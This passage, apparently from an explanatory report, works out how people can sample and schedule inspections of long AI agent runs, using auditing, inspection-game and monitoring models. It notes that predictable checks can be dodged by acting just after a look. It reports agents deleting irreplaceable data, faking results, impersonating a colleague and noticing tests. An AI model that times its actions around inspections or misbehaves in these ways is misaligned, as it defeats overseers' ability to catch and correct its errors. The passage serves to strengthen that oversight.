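Sampling also can't reveal what the trajectory leaves out. The PCAOB notes that auditors can't find missing items by sampling the recorded ones. Similarly, a sample of an agent's steps won't include a backup it should have made but didn't, or the actions of a script that kept no log. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) argues that supporting a claim about an agent's conduct requires records that are complete and cover the relevant actions. A digital signature doesn't prove that a log is complete, because someone could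 delete entries before signing it.

### When only one step is bad

If serious errors kept arriving at the example's hazard rate, an eight-hour run would contain an average of 1.6. Random sampling is poor at finding so few errors.

| Bad steps in a 960-step run | Chance that 300 random steps include one | Steps to read for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 912 |
| 2 | 53% | 745 |
| 5 | 85% | 432 |
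| 10 | 98% | 248 |

If a run has a single bad step, the chance of reading it is the fraction of steps read, 300/960, or about 31%. In a run ten times as long, reading 300 steps would include the bad step only about 3% of the time, though it would measure the overall error rate about as well.

Random samples are better for finding frequent problems than rare ones. They will probably reveal that an agent often skips its tests, but will often miss a single command that exposed a password. The PCAOB tells auditors to examine every item where relying on a sample would be an unjustified risk, and to sample only from the rest.

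### Weighting steps by possible harm

Auditors can also give larger items a higher chance of selection. In monetary-unit sampling, they select individual dollars from an account and examine the invoice that contains each one. Suppose an auditor samples 60 dollars from a $1 million account by picking a random starting point and then taking every 16,667th dollar. A $50,000 invoice is certain to be examined, while a $1,000 invoice has a 6% chance.

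For an agent, the person can replace dollars with the harm a step could do, measured in hours of repair. Suppose 48 steps of the eight-hour run could change something outside the workspace, the folder or test environment where the agent works. Eight of those steps are irreversible, and a mistake in any of them could take 40 hours to repair. A mistake in one of the other 40 steps could take four hours, and a mistake in one of the 912 steps inside the workspace could take half an hour.

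The possible harm adds up to 936 hours. The person selects 100 of these hours by taking one every 9.36 hours. The sample is certain to include all eight irreversible steps. Each of the other 40 steps outside the workspace has a 43% chance of being included, and each step inside it has a 5% chance. The person reads only about 74 steps, because several of the selected hours fall in the same irreversible step.

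Unlike the value on an invoice, these estimates of harm are guesses. Reading all 48 steps outside the workspace requires less guessing and takes eight minutes. A person with time for 300 steps can then choose the other 252 at random from inside the workspace. Choosing all 300 at random would include only about 15 of the 48. If there is one bad step inside the workspace, reading all the outside steps lowers the chance of reading it only from 31% to 28%.

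The person also needs a reliable way to find the 48 steps. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that 0.3% of 355,942 tool calls in real coding sessions matched patterns for irreversible commands, such as deleting a folder and its contents. At that rate, a 960-step run would contain about three. But a text search can miss dangerous steps. In a safety audit of agent runs, *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* flagged 65 unsafe actions, 75% of which were irreversible. A keyword search missed 77% of the 65. Software that records which steps changed files elsewhere or contacted other systems would be a better guide than the wording of a command.

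Some serious harm also happens inside the workspace. In one run from the same study, an agent ran out of disk space and cleared the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. Weeks of computation were lost, but the benchmark scored the task as solved. Other agents faked results, which affect nothing outside the workspace until somebody uses them. Every step should therefore still have some chance of being selected, as both auditing standards require when auditors sample items.

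### Steps that share a mistake

The formula (1 − p)^n assumes that an error in one step doesn't make errors in other steps more likely. This assumption matters when someone uses a few runs to judge all of an agent's work, but not when they draw conclusions only about the run they sampled. If one of that run's 960 steps is bad, a random sample of 300 steps has a 31% chance of including it, whatever caused the error.

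Steps in the same run follow the same plan, so they share its mistakes. If the agent misread the requirements in one run, 30 steps from that run may all show the mistake, while 30 steps from another run show none. A person who reads only the second run is then unlikely to find the mistake in the first, however many steps they read.

Researchers who study disease in livestock have the same problem, because animals in one herd tend to catch the same infections. *Incidence rate of Rift Valley fever exposure in humans and livestock* adjusts for this with a number called the design effect:

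D = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of animals from each herd, or steps from each run. The correlation, ρ, is 1 if members of the same group are identical, and 0 if they are no more alike than members of different groups. Dividing the sample size by D gives the number of independent observations that would provide as much information.

Suppose a person reads 30 steps from each of ten runs and finds no errors. If ρ is 0.2, D is 6.8, so the 300 steps are worth only about 44 independent ones. By the rule of three, the highest plausible error rate is then about 7%, compared with 1% if all 300 steps were independent. The table gives other ways to choose 300 steps.

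| Runs sampled | Steps from each run | Equivalent independent steps | Highest plausible error rate if all are clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 | 300 | 1% |
| 60 | 5 | 167 | 1.8% |
| 10 | 30 | 44 | 7% |
| 1 | 300 | 5 | 46% |

(The last figure comes from the exact formula, since the rule of three is too rough for five observations.) Reading more of a single run hardly helps. The formula in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) implies that a sample from one group can never provide more information than 1/ρ independent observations, which is five here.

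The value of 0.2 comes from the livestock study, which used it because the correlation is no higher for most infectious livestock diseases. The right value for agents is uncertain. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, errors were much more likely right after another error, and the correlation between neighboring steps works out to about 0.37 in software engineering and 0.53 in computer use. But if errors spread only from one step to the next, the correlation would be below 0.05 for steps five apart, so thirty steps scattered across a long run would be almost independent.

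Some errors affect steps much later in the run. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that models make more errors once their context contains earlier ones, and estimated that 20% to 48% of failures on three agent benchmarks followed a similar pattern. A misread requirement can also affect every later step that depends on it. So the correlation between distant steps is probably above zero, but these results don't establish that it is as high as 0.2.

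A person can't estimate ρ from a sample with no errors, because the estimate requires errors to compare. They could instead estimate it from older runs with known errors, or calculate the limit for several values of ρ.

Even separate runs on similar tasks can resemble each other. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026) ran an agent ten times on each of 36 facts and measured a correlation of 0.077 between runs on the same fact. That correlation multiplies the number of runs needed by 1.69 (the design effect), so a comparison that would need 97 independent runs per group would need 164 of these. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) treats repeated runs of one model on one task as a single group for the same reason. To learn how an agent performs in general, a person should therefore sample different tasks as well as different runs.

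### Steps, stretches or whole runs

Random steps are hard to understand out of context, so a person may prefer to read a continuous block. IAASA says that a block is rarely a valid sample, because neighboring items tend to be alike. If errors spread only from each step to the next, at the rates above, a 300-step block would estimate the error rate about as precisely as 137 random steps in software engineering and about 93 in computer use.

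Reading every tenth step spreads the sample across the trajectory, but IAASA warns against an interval that matches a pattern in the data. If an agent repeats a cycle of nine edits and one test run, the sample will contain either only test runs or none.

A person can understand some mistakes only by reading several steps together. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner" and sent the question, addressed to Alex, to a different colleague. It then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply.

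The run had 98 actions, and only the renaming and the message changed anything outside the agent. A random sample of ten actions would have had about a 10% chance of including the renaming and a 1% chance of including both. Most of the sample would have shown the agent waiting, so the person might have learned that it was stuck but not why. Someone who read only the renaming and the message could have worked out what went wrong.

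Other failures build up gradually and have no such decisive moment, as in about 43% of the failed runs in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*. Checking only the last step is also unreliable, since it looked correct in 84% of the failed software and computer-use runs. A person may have to read the whole run to understand failures like these.

However, reading whole runs is a slow way to estimate how often an agent fails. If a person reads ten runs and finds no serious errors, as many as 26% of the agent's runs could still contain one. To lower that figure to 5%, the person would need to read 59 runs without finding a serious error, which would take about 157 hours for runs as long as the one in the example.

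A mixture of the three methods is more practical. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) recommends reading some logs in full and only the start and end of others, and suggests reading about five turns on either side of a moment of interest. In the eight-hour run, reading that much context around all 48 outside steps could mean reading 528 steps, more than half the run. Doing so only for the eight irreversible ones would take up to 88. Adding the other 40 outside steps brings the total to 128, which leaves 172 of a 300-step budget for random steps. The extra context lowers the chance of finding a single bad step elsewhere from 28% to about 21%.

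### Choosing which runs to read

Researchers who review agent logs often read more of the runs most likely to contain problems. *Harness-Bench* (2026) selected 80 runs for each combination of model and harness, usually 60 that fell short of full marks and 20 that earned them. An AI model then classified the errors. The study also recorded each run's chance of selection, which is needed to correct for the uneven sampling.

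Suppose 900 of an agent's 1,000 runs passed their tests and 100 failed. A person reads 20 of the passing runs and finds serious damage in two, then reads 60 of the failing runs and finds it in 30. That is 40% of the runs they read. But if 10% of all the passing runs and half of all the failing runs are damaged, the totals are 90 and 50, so the best estimate of the agent's overall rate is 14%.

Dubois and colleagues also recommend looking at successful runs that finished suspiciously quickly, since the agent may have found an unintended shortcut. If software is used to flag problems, they advise sampling the logs it didn't flag to find out what it misses. If a person reads 300 random unflagged runs and finds nothing wrong, then by the rule of three, probably fewer than about 1% of unflagged runs contain a problem the person would recognize.

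Someone who writes a checklist from one set of logs should test it on different logs. *Canonical Procedural Actions* (2026), which developed a way of labeling customer-service agents' actions, used six separate batches of 32 logs to build and audit its labels and kept 20 more unopened for a final evaluation.

A sample can easily omit the longest runs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* excluded seven logs of more than 200,000 characters because "nobody, human or model, reads those in one pass", so its findings don't cover the longest runs. Reading part of every long run would at least keep them in the sample.

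There is no agreed sample size for this kind of work. Dubois and colleagues list the number of logs needed to validate an automated scanner as an open question, and used 25% of the dataset in their own example. Based on the auditing formulas, a fixed percentage seems to be the wrong target for estimating an error rate, because the number of logs a person needs to read depends much more on how rare the errors are than on how many logs exist.

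## Fixed, random and triggered looks

Auditors often choose items at random, but the schedules for inspecting an agent have so far been regular. A person could also look at random times, or only when a finding, an alert or a question gives them a reason. Two schedules can take the same amount of the person's time but differ greatly in how long an error lasts.

### Regular and random times

In the eight-hour example, if the person looks every 55 minutes and misses nothing, an accidental error goes unnoticed for half an interval on average, or about 27 minutes.

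Looks could also come at random, still 55 minutes apart on average, with the same chance of a look in the next minute however long ago the last one was. Statisticians call this a Poisson process. An error would then go unnoticed for 55 minutes on average, twice as long as on the regular schedule, because the longer gaps cover more of the day and most errors fall into them. The person would lose about 16 minutes an hour to looks and rework, instead of 11.

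A compromise is to divide the day into 55-minute blocks and inspect the agent at a random moment in each. The average wait for the next inspection is then 32 minutes, and the person loses about 12 minutes an hour.

Some randomness is useful when the work has a cycle. Suppose an agent starts a rented server at ten past every hour and shuts it down at ten to. Someone who checks the running servers on the hour will never see it, but someone who checks at a random time has a two in three chance. The trajectory would still show the agent starting the server.

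Regular looks are also easy to predict. Anyone who knows the schedule can act just after a look and have 55 minutes before the next one. The table compares the three schedules, and its last column covers an action that takes ten minutes and leaves no trace.

| Timing of looks | Average wait of an accidental error | Average wait of an error made just after a look | Chance of seeing a ten-minute action that starts just after a look |
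|---|---|---|---|
| Every 55 minutes | 27 minutes | 55 minutes | 0% |
| One random moment in each 55-minute block | 32 minutes | 55 minutes | 2% |
| Poisson, 55 minutes apart on average | 55 minutes | 55 minutes | 17% |

Poisson looks are better than regular looks only for the short action. If the damage stays visible, they do no better even against someone who knows the schedule, and they do much worse against accidents.

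### A game between inspector and inspected

An agent doesn't time its accidental mistakes to avoid inspection. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) places such accidents under quality control and separates them from inspection games, in which an opponent acts strategically. For an agent, the opponent might be an outsider who has hidden malicious instructions in a web page. According to *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir), the theory began with arms control in the 1960s and later spread to auditing and accounting.

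*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) gives a simple example about tickets on public transport. The fare is f, the fine for traveling without a ticket is b, and checking one passenger costs e, which is less than the fine. Each cell lists the inspector's payoff first and the passenger's second.

| | Passenger pays | Passenger doesn't pay |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector checks | f − e, −f | b − e, −b |
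| Inspector doesn't check | f, −f | 0, 0 |

If the inspector always checks, passengers pay their fares and the checks waste money. If the inspector then stops checking, passengers stop paying, and checking becomes worthwhile again. The only equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone, is for both to choose at random.

Let p be the chance of a check. A passenger who pays loses f, and one who doesn't loses pb on average. The two are equal when

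p = f/b

A check costs e and brings in the fine, b, only if the passenger hasn't paid. So when the share of passengers who don't pay is e/b, the inspector gains nothing by checking more or less often. With a fare of €3, a fine of €60 and a cost of €1.50 per check, the inspector checks 5% of passengers and 2.5% of passengers don't pay. If the cost of a check halved, the inspector would still check 5%, but only 1.25% of passengers wouldn't pay.

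In equilibrium, ticket fines exactly cover the cost of the checks. But in 1997 Munich's city treasurer complained that ticket inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost. Avenhaus suggests one reason was that the checks weren't purely random, since habitual fare dodgers often recognized the inspectors before they could start. Some AI models remark on being tested, so the setting should not reveal a look, as a test account would if it appeared only before an inspection.

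### Secret schedules

The rule p = f/b doesn't carry over directly, because an agent pays no fine. Games about how long a violation lasts don't need a fine. In the ones Avenhaus and Krieger analyze, one side can start a violation at any moment and wants it to last as long as possible. The inspector has a fixed number of looks and wants to find the violation quickly. A final inspection always reveals it.

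Suppose a person has eight looks during the eight-hour run and a thorough audit at the end. If the other side can see each look, the person should space them evenly, 53 minutes apart. A violation that starts just after a look will then last 53 minutes.

If the other side can't see the looks, the person can do much better. Diamond (1982), in *Minimax Policies for Unobservable Inspections*, worked out the best secret schedule. With k looks in a period of length t₀, the average delay is close to

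t₀/(2k + 2/3)

To make eight looks in eight hours, the person picks a random starting delay of up to about 58 minutes and then looks roughly every 58 minutes. The schedule requires only this one random number. Because the start is random, the next look is about 29 minutes away on average from any moment before the last half hour, so none of those moments is better than another for starting a violation.

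An accidental error would go unnoticed for about 28 minutes under this schedule, compared with 27 when the looks are regular. A random start therefore gives most of the protection people hope to get from random looks, with almost no extra delay. But it works only while the looks stay secret, because someone who notices one can predict the rest.

A person who isn't sure of keeping the looks secret can space them evenly instead. In *Unannounced Interim Inspections*, Avenhaus and Krieger (2010) advised that if the authorities couldn't agree on which assumptions to use, European nuclear inspectors should plan for a plant operator who sees each inspection. The inspectors could then announce the dates. The 53-minute limit in the example doesn't depend on secrecy either.

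The best time to look also depends on how reliable the look is. With one visible look in the eight-hour run, a person who never misses a violation should look after four hours. If the look has only a 50% chance of revealing a violation, the best time under Avenhaus's formula is earlier, at two hours and 40 minutes. A violation then lasts five hours and 20 minutes on average, whether it starts at the beginning of the run or just after the look.

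### Dodge's sampling plan

A person can also let what they find set the rate, as Senders's conditional rule did for dials. In 1943 the statistician Harold Dodge published a plan of this kind for factories that make items one after another. Hryniewicz (2011), in *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes*, sets it out in two steps:

1. Check every item until i items in a row are good.
2. Then check only a fraction f of the items. At the first faulty one, go back to checking everything.

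In the second step, an inspector can take every tenth item, give each item a 10% chance of being picked, or pick one at random from each group of ten. Looks can be timed in the same three ways.

If a share p of the items is faulty, and faults are independent of each other, the long-run share that the inspector checks is

f / (f + (1 − f)(1 − p)^i)

With i = 50, f = 0.1 and p = 1%, the inspector checks about 65 items on average before finding 50 good ones in a row. The sampling phase then lasts an average of 1,000 items, of which the inspector checks 100. That makes 165 checks in 1,065 items, or about 16%.

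| Share of items that are faulty | Share checked | Share still faulty after the checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 600 | 11% | 0.15% |
| 1% | 16% | 0.8% |
| 4% | 46% | 2.2% |
| 10% | 96% | 0.4% |

The last column assumes that the inspector replaces every faulty item they find. Its values never rise above about 2.2%, because the inspector soon returns to checking every item if the process is worse. Dodge designed the plan to guarantee such a limit.

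The plan is weak against rare errors. In the example, with one serious error per 600 steps, a person would read about 11% of the steps and so catch about 11% of the errors. The plan suits common faults that matter when they add up, such as untested changes or sloppy data entries.

Dodge assumed a constant fault rate. Lieberman (1953), in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan*, proved that the plan still guarantees a limit without that assumption, but a higher one. With i = 50 and f = 0.1, the limit rises from 2.2% to 15%. Hryniewicz explains that this worst case assumes a process run by an all-knowing "evil demon", which makes only good items while the inspector checks everything and only bad ones during sampling. Critics call that unrealistic for a factory, and it is just as unlikely for accidental errors by an agent. The worst case would matter with an opponent who can tell whether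 the inspector is checking everything or sampling.

A sudden decline is more plausible. If an agent starts getting 10% of its steps wrong during the sampling phase, the person will read a bad one after about 100 more steps, or 50 minutes in the example. By then the agent will have taken about nine other bad steps that nobody has read. In a factory, those items may already have shipped, but the agent's trajectory still contains the steps, so the person can go back and read the ones they skipped. One later version of Dodge's plan similarly checks the whole batch from which a faulty item came.

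Other versions change how quickly the inspector reacts. In one, the inspector goes back to full checking only if a second fault appears soon after the first, which avoids constant switching. In another, the inspector also checks the next four items after a fault, to guard against a sudden drop in quality. Multi-level plans cut the checking rate in stages as good results accumulate. A person inspecting an agent might wait for a second clumsy comment before reading everything again, but should do so after a single exposed password.

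The formula for the share checked applies to long production lines. Mayureesawan (2014), in *A Study of the Effect of Length of Production Line*, simulated lines of 200 to 15,000 items and found the formula accurate at every setting tested once a line reached 2,000 items. The eight-hour run has 960 steps, and the person reads at least the first 50 in full. If 1% of steps are faulty, the person would read about 21% of them all rather than 16%. Reading that 21% would take 34 minutes at ten seconds per step.

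### Updating the hazard rate

Dodge's plan forgets everything at the first fault. A Bayesian estimate keeps the whole record and gives each new result its proper weight.

The simplest version treats the person's initial belief as if it were a short record. Suppose they expect 0.2 serious errors an hour but aren't very sure of it, and count that belief as one error in five hours. Their estimate of the hazard rate is then

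(1 + errors found) / (5 + hours reviewed)

The square-root rule turns each estimate into an interval.

| Record so far | Estimated hazard per hour | Best interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 55 minutes |
| 8 hours, no errors | 0.077 | 88 minutes |
| 40 hours, no errors | 0.022 | 2 hours 44 minutes |
| 40 hours, one error | 0.044 | 1 hour 56 minutes |

After 40 clean hours, one serious error shortens the Bayesian interval by less than a third, whereas under Dodge's plan the person would go back to checking everything. The smaller adjustment is right if the hazard has stayed constant, because even a reliable agent makes an occasional error, but Dodge's plan is safer if the error might mean that something has changed. A person can combine the two by reading closely for a while after an error and returning to the Bayesian interval if nothing else turns up.

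If the person catches only half of the serious errors, 40 hours without a discovery count as only 20, and the best interval is about two hours.

### Trust in a new model or task

A record of clean runs is evidence about a particular model doing a particular kind of work. People may keep relying on that record after the model or the work changes. Anthropic found that the longest stretches of unattended work in Claude Code grew smoothly across model releases. One explanation it suggests is that frequent users build up trust in the tool over time. If so, some of that trust comes from experience with earlier models. But more ambitious tasks or improvements to the product could produce the same pattern.

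Suppose a person has 40 clean hours with an agent and looks every two hours and 44 minutes. They then give it a new kind of task, for which the hazard is 0.2 an hour. If they keep the old interval, they lose about 18 minutes an hour to looks and rework, when they could lose 11. If they instead go back to looking every 55 minutes and the new task turns out to be as safe as the old one, they lose about six minutes an hour when they could lose four. Keeping the long interval on a riskier task therefore wastes about seven minutes an hour, compared with about two for shortening it unnecessarily.

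The person could keep part of the old record by counting each old hour as 15 minutes, so that 40 clean hours become ten. The estimated hazard would then be 0.067 an hour and the best interval 95 minutes. The person has to judge how much to count the old hours. They should count for more after a small update to the same model on the same codebase than after a move from writing tests to managing live servers.

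### Alerts from a monitor

A scheduled look may come long after an error, but an automated monitor can call the person as soon as it flags a step. In the test of manual approval, Claude Code's monitor stopped 89% of dangerous commands. If a monitor caught 89% of all serious errors in the eight-hour example, the hazard from the errors it missed would be 0.022 an hour, down from 0.2. The best interval between looks is inversely proportional to the square root of the hazard, so it would triple, from 55 minutes to two hours and 45 minutes.

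The 89% comes from clearly dangerous commands. The safety startup Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into real coding trajectories, and Anthropic reports that the monitor missed 12% of them at first and 7% after improvements. The best interval would be 2.9 times as long with a 12% miss rate and 3.8 times as long with a 7% miss rate, so the uncertainty in the miss rate matters little.

The type of error matters much more. Claude Code's monitor checks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. It isn't designed to detect when the agent has misread a requirement. If only half of the serious errors are the kind it checks for, the monitor removes about 45% of the hazard, and the best interval rises only to 74 minutes.

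The tripled interval also assumes that the person can see the errors the monitor misses. In Anthropic's test, people were only about a third as likely to refuse a dangerous command if the monitor had let it through. Suppose a person can recognize only a third of the errors the monitor misses and never notices the rest. The hazard that looks can reduce is then only 0.007 an hour, and the best interval is about four hours and 45 minutes. The person looks less often because each look can catch fewer errors, even though two thirds of the errors the monitor misses will reach the final result.

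A monitor can also return control to the person. In Claude Code, a blocked agent usually finds another approach or asks the user for permission. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to manual approval of actions. Like Dodge's plan, this rule increases checking after signs of trouble, but it allows a few isolated blocks. At Gusto, a payroll company, about 10% of sessions included at least one block.

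### False alarms

When serious errors are rare, even an accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a monitor catches 89% of serious errors in the eight-hour run and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless steps. The run has an average of 1.6 serious errors and about 958 harmless steps, so the monitor produces about 1.4 genuine alerts and about 9.6 false ones, which means about one alert in eight is genuine.

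If the person spends five minutes on each of the 11 alerts, they lose 55 minutes. The remaining scheduled looks and undetected errors take another 29 minutes, for a total of 84, compared with 88 without the monitor. Investigating false alarms uses up almost all the time the monitor saves. If the monitor wrongly flagged only 0.1% of harmless steps, the total would fall to about 41 minutes.

The person doesn't have to open every alert immediately. An alert with a one in eight chance of being genuine is worth a five-minute interruption if the next look is more than about 40 minutes away. Otherwise it can wait for that look, unless it concerns something that can't be undone. A monitor that blocks a step without alerting anyone avoids the interruption, but a false alarm then slows the agent down.

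### Questions from the agent

An agent can also prompt a look by stopping to ask a question, and how much the person learns depends on the type of question. Besides the choices between approaches and requests for approval mentioned earlier, Anthropic found that 21% of Claude Code's stops were to gather diagnostic information or test results, 13% were to clarify a vague request and 12% were to ask for missing passwords or access. A question about a vague request shows the person an assumption the agent was about to make, while a request for a password reveals little about the quality of the work.

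A question from the agent is a convenient time for a look because it has already interrupted the person. If the agent asks something 40 minutes after the last look and the next is due in 15 minutes, the person can read the recent steps while answering and restart the interval. They should read more than the part the question is about, since the agent may not have detected its worst mistake.

An agent's silence is weaker evidence about whether something has gone wrong. Anthropic warns that Claude may not stop at the right moments and may ask unnecessary questions. In the eight-hour example, each hour has an 18% chance of a serious error. Suppose the agent asks a question in half of the hours with a serious error and in a tenth of the hours without one. After an hour with no questions, the chance that the hour contained a serious error is still 11%.

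## One person supervising several agents

A person supervising several agents can't schedule inspections of each one separately, because inspecting one delays inspecting the others. Pilots monitoring instruments and people operating teams of robots have the same problem.

### Carbonell's queueing model

Senders's dial experiments treated every dial as equally important. Carbonell (1966), in *A Queueing Model of Many-Instrument Visual Sampling*, added the cost of missing something. In his model, a pilot's instruments compete for attention. While the pilot looks at one, the others wait in a queue, and the pilot next looks at the one that would be riskiest to ignore. The risk is

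risk = C × P/(1 − P)

C is the loss if the instrument exceeds its limit, and P is the chance that it has done so since the pilot last looked. When P is small, P/(1 − P) is almost equal to P, so the risk is roughly C × P.

Suppose the harm from passing the limit is rated 100 for the fuel gauge and 1 for the roll indicator, which shows how far the plane is tilting sideways. If the chances of being past the limit are 0.1% and 20%, the risks are 0.1 and 0.25, so the pilot looks at the roll indicator. If the reading is well within its limit, its risk drops to almost zero, and the other risks keep rising until one of them is the highest.

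The model calculates P from the last reading and any correction the pilot has made. The range of possible values widens with time, partly because the pilot forgets and partly because the plane may drift steadily in one direction. If the pilot ignores an instrument for long enough, P approaches 1 and P/(1 − P) grows without limit, so the pilot eventually checks even an unimportant instrument.

### The test on pilots

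Senders, Carbonell and Ward (1969) tested the model for NASA in *Human Visual Sampling Processes*. Three Air National Guard pilots, each with more than 5,000 flying hours, flew a landing approach to Boston's Logan Airport in a simulator. Electrodes around their eyes recorded where they looked, and a computer recorded the instrument readings ten times a second. Afterward, the pilots answered questions about how much each instrument mattered and how far its reading could stray before they would act.

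The experimenters put these answers and the recorded signals into a computer simulation of the model, which chose an instrument to look at every 0.4 seconds for 240 looks. They ran it seven times, covering different pilots and phases of the flight. The average difference between the model's and the pilot's share of looks at an instrument ranged from 1 to 3.6 percentage points across the runs.

They also tested a fixed Nyquist model, in which pilots divide their attention in proportion to each signal's bandwidth. The table shows how closely each model's predictions correlated with what the pilots did.

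| Pilot and phase of flight | Fixed Nyquist model | Queueing model |
|---|---|---|
| First pilot, level flight and descent | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| First pilot, turn | 0.73 | 0.97 |
| Second pilot, level flight and descent | 0.19 | 0.99 |
| Second pilot, turn | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Third pilot, turn | 0.90 | 0.98 |

The Nyquist model did worst on the third pilot's final approach, where most of its correlations were negative. Senders and colleagues thought this pilot was controlling the plane very tightly. The more closely he watched an instrument, the less he let it move, so the instruments he looked at most had some of the steadiest readings. Similarly, someone who corrects an agent every few minutes would see little drift and might wrongly conclude that the agent hardly needs supervision.

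In a variable version of the Nyquist model, the bandwidth changes with the pilot and the maneuver. Senders and colleagues discussed this version but didn't test it, because they would have had to work out what each instrument showed each time a pilot looked at it.

The comparison gives the queueing model an advantage, because the experimenters adjusted some of its constants to fit each pilot and phase. One pilot erased some of his answers about costs and wrote new ones, but the erased answers fitted his eye movements better. The test also covered only the share of looks each instrument received, not the order or timing of the looks. Senders and colleagues thought it was too early to use the model to design cockpits. Their results are good evidence that pilots consider costs as well as how fast things change, but weak evidence for the exact formula.

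### Dividing a fixed number of looks

Suppose a person supervises three agents running for eight hours and can spend one hour in total inspecting them, enough for 12 five-minute inspections. The square-root rule would call for about 26, so the person has to ration inspections.

As before, an agent that gets n looks an hour has an expected loss of λL/(2n) an hour. As n increases, this loss falls at a rate of λL/(2n²). If that rate is higher for one agent than for another, the person can reduce the total loss by moving looks from the second agent to the first. The total loss is lowest when the rates are equal, which happens when each agent's n is proportional to its √(λL).

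| Agent's task | Serious errors per hour (λ) | Minutes of rework per unnoticed hour (L) | √(λL) | Looks | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building a feature | 0.2 | 60 | 3.5 | 4 | 2 hours |
| Writing documentation | 0.1 | 30 | 1.7 | 2 | 4 hours |
| Updating payment records | 0.05 | 540 | 5.2 | 6 | 80 minutes |

The payments agent makes the fewest errors but gets half the looks, because its errors do the most damage. If each look catches any error present, the three agents lose about 4.8 hours to rework over the day. Giving each agent four looks would raise the loss to about 5.6 hours. Dividing the looks in proportion to error rate alone would give the payments agent only two and raise the loss to about 8.6 hours.

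If some agents take longer to check than others, the number of looks each agent gets should be proportional to √(λL/c). Of two equally risky agents, the one whose work is quicker to check therefore gets more looks.

A person can also choose which agent to check one look at a time, as Carbonell's pilot does with instruments. His formula gives each instrument a fixed loss, but an agent's error does more damage the longer it goes unnoticed. To allow for this, the person can multiply λL by the square of the hours since the last look and check the agent with the highest result. Suppose they last saw the feature agent two hours ago, the documentation agent three hours ago and the payments agent one hour ago. The results are 48, 27 and 27, so the feature agent is next. Over time, this rule divides the looks in nearly the same proportions as the table.

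These calculations assume that the agents' errors are unrelated. Carbonell's model made a similar assumption about instruments, and its predictions were least accurate for the rate of climb, airspeed and altitude, which carry overlapping information. Agents that share instructions may all misread them in the same way. A person who finds such a mistake in one agent's work should immediately check the other agents' work for it, even if their next inspections aren't due.

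### Fan-out

Researchers who study robot teams call the number of robots one person can operate at once the fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, measured a robot's autonomy by its neglect time, which is how long it can work while the operator ignores it. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to deal with it before it can be left alone again. The usual estimate is

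fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

While one robot works unattended, the operator can deal with several others, and the extra 1 counts the first robot. In the eight-hour example, a person who inspects the agent every 55 minutes leaves it alone for 50 minutes and spends five inspecting it. The fan-out is 50/5 + 1, or 11 agents.

The extra 1 applies only if a machine keeps working while the operator deals with it, as a car keeps moving while someone steers it. If agents pause for each inspection, at most 10 of the 11 would be working at any moment.

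In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood tested the idea with simulated robots in mazes. Their first participants were paid to take part, and some made little effort, so they switched to races with cash prizes. Eight people competed in each set of races, each using 18 robots to find ten hidden targets as quickly as possible. Olsen and Wood measured fan-out as the average number of robots moving.

| What the robot did at an obstacle | Fan-out with 35% obstacles | Fan-out with 22% obstacles |
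|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Bounced off and kept trying | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| Planned a way around it | 5.1 | 9.1 |

More capable robots and easier mazes both raised the fan-out, as the formula predicts. But even in the best case, people kept only about half of their 18 robots moving.

The experimenters couldn't measure interaction time directly, because people spend much of it thinking. They inferred it by dividing the average time a robot stayed active by the fan-out. The formula predicts the same result for all three kinds of robot, since people controlled them in the same way. In the first two sets of races, the differences weren't statistically significant. A smaller display, which forced people to scroll, increased the inferred interaction time by 25% to 46%.

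Interaction time also seemed to rise with the number of robots in use. When the experimenters slowed the robots that bounced off obstacles, people kept an average of 4.4 moving instead of 1.6, and the inferred interaction time was about 40% longer. Olsen and Wood attributed this to the time people spent monitoring the robots and switching between them. If the same happens with agents, an inspection that takes five minutes when a person supervises one agent will take longer when they supervise ten.

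### Trust and neglect time

Olsen and Wood first tried to measure neglect time by letting robots run until they stopped making progress. In practice, people left robots alone for much less time than that. They redirected a robot when they saw it heading for a dead end, and often gave it only short trips they were sure it could complete.

*Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) splits neglect time into how long a robot can work by itself and how long the person thinks it can. The robot's ability sets an upper limit on fan-out, the number of robots one person can handle. Actual fan-out falls further below that limit as the gap between the robot's ability and the person's estimate grows. In the paper's study, the two most common older models both overestimated fan-out, and the new model was more accurate.

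Misjudging how long an agent can work unattended can waste the person's time or the agent's. If an agent can work safely for two hours but the person checks it every 20 minutes, most of the checks are unnecessary. If the person expects it to run for two hours and it gets stuck after one, it may sit idle for the second hour.

### Why eleven agents is too many

Inspecting 11 agents takes up all of a person's time. Each agent also creates about five and a half minutes of rework an hour, which adds up to about an hour of rework every hour for 11 agents. A person who has to fix the mistakes by hand can keep up with only five agents, and has almost no time left for other work.

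The person also has to remember what each agent is doing. Suppose that switching among different tasks adds three minutes to each look, for a total of eight minutes. With looks still 55 minutes apart, the person can supervise only six agents. The square-root rule would lengthen the interval to 69 minutes, enough for eight agents, but each agent would then lose more time to unnoticed errors.

Queues for the person's attention lower the limit further. The estimate of 11 assumes that the person can check the agents in a regular rotation, but agents that stop to ask questions do so at unpredictable times, and sometimes several need help at once. Cummings and colleagues later extended the fan-out formula to include the time that machines spend waiting for the operator.

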